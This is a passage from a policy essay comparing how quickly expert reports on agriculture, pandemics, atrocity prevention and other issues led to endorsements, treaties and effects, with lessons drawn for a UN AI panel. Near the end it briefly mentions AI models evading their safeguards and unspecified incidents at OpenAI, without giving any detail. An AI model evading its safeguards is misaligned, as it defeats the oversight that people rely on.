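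Despite this restraint, Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF resigned after a draft highlighted the risks of genetically modified crops, Adam (2008) reported in The Guardian. Other accounts differ on who left. Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report*, a sympathetic history, names Syngenta and the industry association CropLife International. IPBES's *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development*, an entry in the biodiversity panel's catalogue of assessments, mentions only Syngenta.

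The companies' complaint had some support outside the industry. *The mobilization of international expertise for global governance in IAASTD* (Labbouz and Treyer, 2010) quotes leaders of an international network of agricultural research centres, who thought the reports minimised the benefits of biotechnology. A Syngenta employee who left the project objected that the experts had not examined the limits of organic farming as closely. According to the final summary, genetically modified crops raised yields by 10–33% in some places and lowered them in others, which supporters and opponents of the technology could each read as favouring the other side.

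At the final meeting, in Johannesburg in April 2008, 58 governments approved the summary. The other three, Australia, Canada and the United States, welcomed the work but did not fully approve it. Canada wanted "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis" of some points. All three are among the world's leading agricultural producers. IPBES warned that their reservations might weaken the assessment's influence, and its entry on the assessment lists no independent review of that influence.

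The timing should have helped, because food prices were rising sharply in April 2008 and people were rioting in several countries. In July 2009 the G8 and other donors pledged $20 billion over three years for farming in poor countries, with special attention to small farmers. This resembles what the experts wanted, but the World Bank's *World Development Report* had made a similar case for small farmers in 2007, so the pledge is weak evidence that anyone used the assessment.

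Supporters think the assessment had a slower kind of influence. Global Agriculture's *Transformation of our food systems* presents a book of essays on a shift in thinking about food. One chapter, according to Weltagrarbericht's *IAASTD10 Table of Contents and Cover*, explains how the assessment helped shape the UN's Sustainable Development Goals of 2015. The book's co-editor Hans Herren also co-chaired the assessment, so he has an interest in finding that it mattered.

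Labbouz and Treyer argue that the assessment failed as an attempt at consensus but succeeded as advocacy for a different kind of farming. Advocacy is a generous standard, because the organisers had promised not to favour any policy. *The politics of global assessments* concludes from the disputes that organisers should design an assessment so that participants negotiate their political differences openly. Experts and companies argued about the evidence on crops, but they also disagreed about what farming is for.

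### Pandemics

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response had a more favourable start. In May 2020, governments asked for a review of the response to COVID-19, and the panel reported a year later, while the disease was still killing thousands of people a day. Its co-chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. Unlike the UN's AI panel, the pandemic panel could make recommendations, and many of them included dates or amounts.

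| What the panel asked for in May 2021 | What governments had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rich countries to give poorer ones a billion vaccine doses by September 2021 | Delivered well under half of them by then |
| A framework convention on pandemics within six months | Adopted a treaty after four years, but nobody can sign it yet |
| Power for WHO to publish outbreak news without a government's approval and inspect sites at short notice | Amended the health regulations without granting these powers |
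| $5–10 billion a year for preparedness | Opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022, which raised about $2 billion in its first year |
| Membership fees to cover two-thirds of WHO's core budget | Agreed in 2022 to reach half by 2030–31 |
| A council of heads of government on health threats | Not created |

Governments therefore acted on most of the list, but usually later and less fully than the panel had asked. The panel tracked their progress in follow-up reports after six months and after a year, and the co-chairs published others in 2023 and 2024. These reports, one of which was called *Transforming or Tinkering?*, made it easy to see what was missing but did not noticeably speed up the treaty.

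The amendments to the International Health Regulations came more quickly. Governments adopted them in June 2024, and they took effect in September 2025. They added a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. But it cannot open for signature until they adopt an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria. Under the annex, countries that find a new pathogen would send samples and genetic data to laboratories elsewhere, and manufacturers that use this material would owe something in return, such as vaccines.

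The annex was due at the World Health Assembly in May 2026, according to WHO. On 1 May negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and three weeks later the Assembly gave them another year. In June WHO appealed to heads of government in its *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026).

Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the African group and the European Union have proposed rival systems and still disagree about where to keep samples and data, who may use them, and when a user starts to owe something. Governments also dispute whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would use to negotiate with each manufacturer. A country that shares a virus early wants to be sure of receiving vaccines later, while laboratories want the data quickly and with few conditions.

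In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", although delegates said their positions were converging (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* also reports some progress, because negotiators now understand the technical problems better. In November they again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The treaty will then need 60 ratifications, so it cannot take effect until at least six years after a panel asked for it to be ready within six months.

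### Intervention against atrocities

The UN failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994 and the massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia in 1995. In 2000 the Canadian government set up an international commission to decide when outsiders should intervene in such cases. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, appeared in December 2001. The commissioners argued that each state must protect its own people, and that other countries take on this responsibility if the state cannot or will not.

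They also made two harder requests. They asked the UN Security Council to adopt criteria for using force, including that it should be a last resort and have a reasonable chance of success. They also asked the Council's five permanent members not to veto action against atrocities when their own vital interests were not at stake.

Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, promoted the principle, and a world summit endorsed it in September 2005, less than four years after the report. But the summit adopted neither the criteria nor the limit on vetoes. The United States did not want criteria to restrict its freedom to act, while Russia and China worried that criteria would make intervention easier. All three could support a general principle that left each decision to the Council.

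In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow the government, and Russia and China complained that it had gone beyond what the Council had approved. They then vetoed several resolutions on Syria. The UN human rights office estimates that more than 306,000 civilians died there in the first ten years of war. Russia and China might have protected Syria's government anyway, but Libya gave them an argument that other countries took seriously.

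A more modest rule followed the request about vetoes. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto. Permanent members can still use the veto, but other governments now have a fixed occasion to demand an explanation.

### The lags compared

The table adds the ozone and climate cases. It counts the years from the first prominent report (for ozone, the first scientific warning) to an endorsement, a binding rule and a measurable effect. An endorsement means governments jointly accepted the main point. A binding rule must be international and in force. A measurable effect is a change in the harm or the behaviour behind it, whatever caused the change.

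| Report | Joint endorsement | Binding international rule | Measurable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (1964) | 6 years: World Health Assembly resolution | 41 years: tobacco convention | 6 years: fewer American adults smoked |
| Ozone (1974) | 11 years: Vienna Convention | 15 years: Montreal Protocol | About 20 years: chlorine in the lower atmosphere began to fall |
| Climate (1990) | Under a year: UN opened treaty talks | 15 years: Kyoto Protocol, with targets for developed countries | No fall in global emissions in the first 33 years |
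| Dams (2000) | 3 years: World Bank, for the values and priorities only | 4 years: EU carbon market rule | None shown |
| Atrocities (2001) | 4 years: world summit | None after 25 years | Disputed |
| Agriculture (2008) | Under a year: 58 governments | None after 18 years | None shown |
| Pandemics (2021) | Under a year: agreement to negotiate a treaty | 4 years: amended health regulations | Unknown until the next pandemic |

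Early endorsement is a poor predictor of later success. Governments endorsed five of the seven reports within four years, but the reports on smoking and ozone, the two with clear effects, were endorsed most slowly. Endorsing a principle requires little of a government, as the 2005 summit showed, so critics should give it less weight than an enforceable rule.

The median time from a report to a binding international rule was 15 years. Two reports have still not led to one, but more than 15 years have passed since each, so they do not change the median. Individual countries often acted faster. The United States required warnings on cigarette packets two years after Terry's report and banned most spray cans containing CFCs four years after the first warning about ozone.

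The two fastest international rules each came after four years. The EU put the dam guidelines into a carbon market law that it was already writing, and WHO's members amended health regulations that already bound them. Governments had to write the pandemic treaty from scratch. As in California, a panel that wants quick action does best to work through a law or treaty that governments are already drafting or revising.

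### What opened the window

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why some ideas suddenly become law after years of neglect. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal, and favourable politics come together, a moment he called a policy window. It can open after a disaster or an election and usually closes quickly, so advocates need to have a proposal ready.

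Persistence mattered most for smoking, where doctors and officials kept publishing for decades and each report gave legislators another chance to act. Climate scientists have been at least as persistent, but with less effect on global emissions. Repeating a proposal keeps it available but doesn't create the political opportunity to adopt it.

A crisis can bring governments to negotiations, as the ozone hole and COVID-19 did. The food crisis of 2008 also made ministers pay attention to farming, but the agricultural experts had offered a long list of options without ranking them, so ministers could not tell from it what to do first. Attention can also fade. Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, as a new variant was spreading, and were still arguing over the annex five years later. A different crisis can also draw attention away, as the attacks of 11 September 2001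 did three months before the report on atrocities came out.

Cheap substitutes helped only in the ozone case. Smoking declined without one, so a substitute is not always necessary. For dams, the available substitute was Chinese money, which helped governments avoid the guidelines.

Powerful sponsors helped secure the treaties on tobacco and ozone and the 2005 endorsement. Canada and Annan could persuade governments to accept a principle but could not make the permanent members give up vetoes. The dam commission's powerful sponsor, the World Bank, turned against it.

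None of the four factors was enough by itself. A crisis and a sponsor together fit the ozone treaty best, while the tobacco convention had a sponsor and decades of evidence but no single crisis. A weakness of Kingdon's account is that a window is easy to identify after a law has passed. The account would be a stronger guide if someone used it to predict which reports governments would take up next.

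Governments had something close to an opportunity to act on AI in September 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI. The problem was visible, but they had no agreed proposal to adopt, and the United States opposed global rules.

### Limits of the comparison

These seven reports are a biased sample. People still write about them because they led to a treaty or caused a memorable dispute, and most expert reports do neither. The share of all expert reports that lead to a binding rule is therefore probably much lower than five in seven. A fairer test would take every assessment published in a given year and follow each for two decades. For environmental subjects, the IPBES catalogue could supply the list of assessments.

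Some of the changes that followed the reports also had other causes. Cigarette consumption per person in the United States peaked in 1963, the year before Terry's committee reported, and taxes and lawsuits later helped reduce it. Campaigners were calling for indigenous peoples' consent long before the dam commission, and they might have won the UN declaration without the commission.

Some of the lags depend on which event the table counts. The dam report's lag is four years only because the table counts the EU's carbon market rule. If the table required a binding rule covering most new dams, the lag would be 26 years so far.

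The biggest problem with a long wait for AI is that the technology changes quickly. A 15-year wait after the UN panel's first report would last until July 2041. That report described a large gain in AI capabilities within 16 months, and 15 years is about eleven times as long. Cigarettes caused cancer in 2005 in much the same way as in 1964, so the evidence in Terry's report was still useful when the convention took effect. But a finding about how a particular AI model evades its safeguards may be out of date within a year or two.

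Findings about how companies behave may stay accurate for longer. If developers still check their own risk thresholds in 2030, the panel's finding about that practice will still be true even if the models have changed, and a legislator could use it without waiting for another report.
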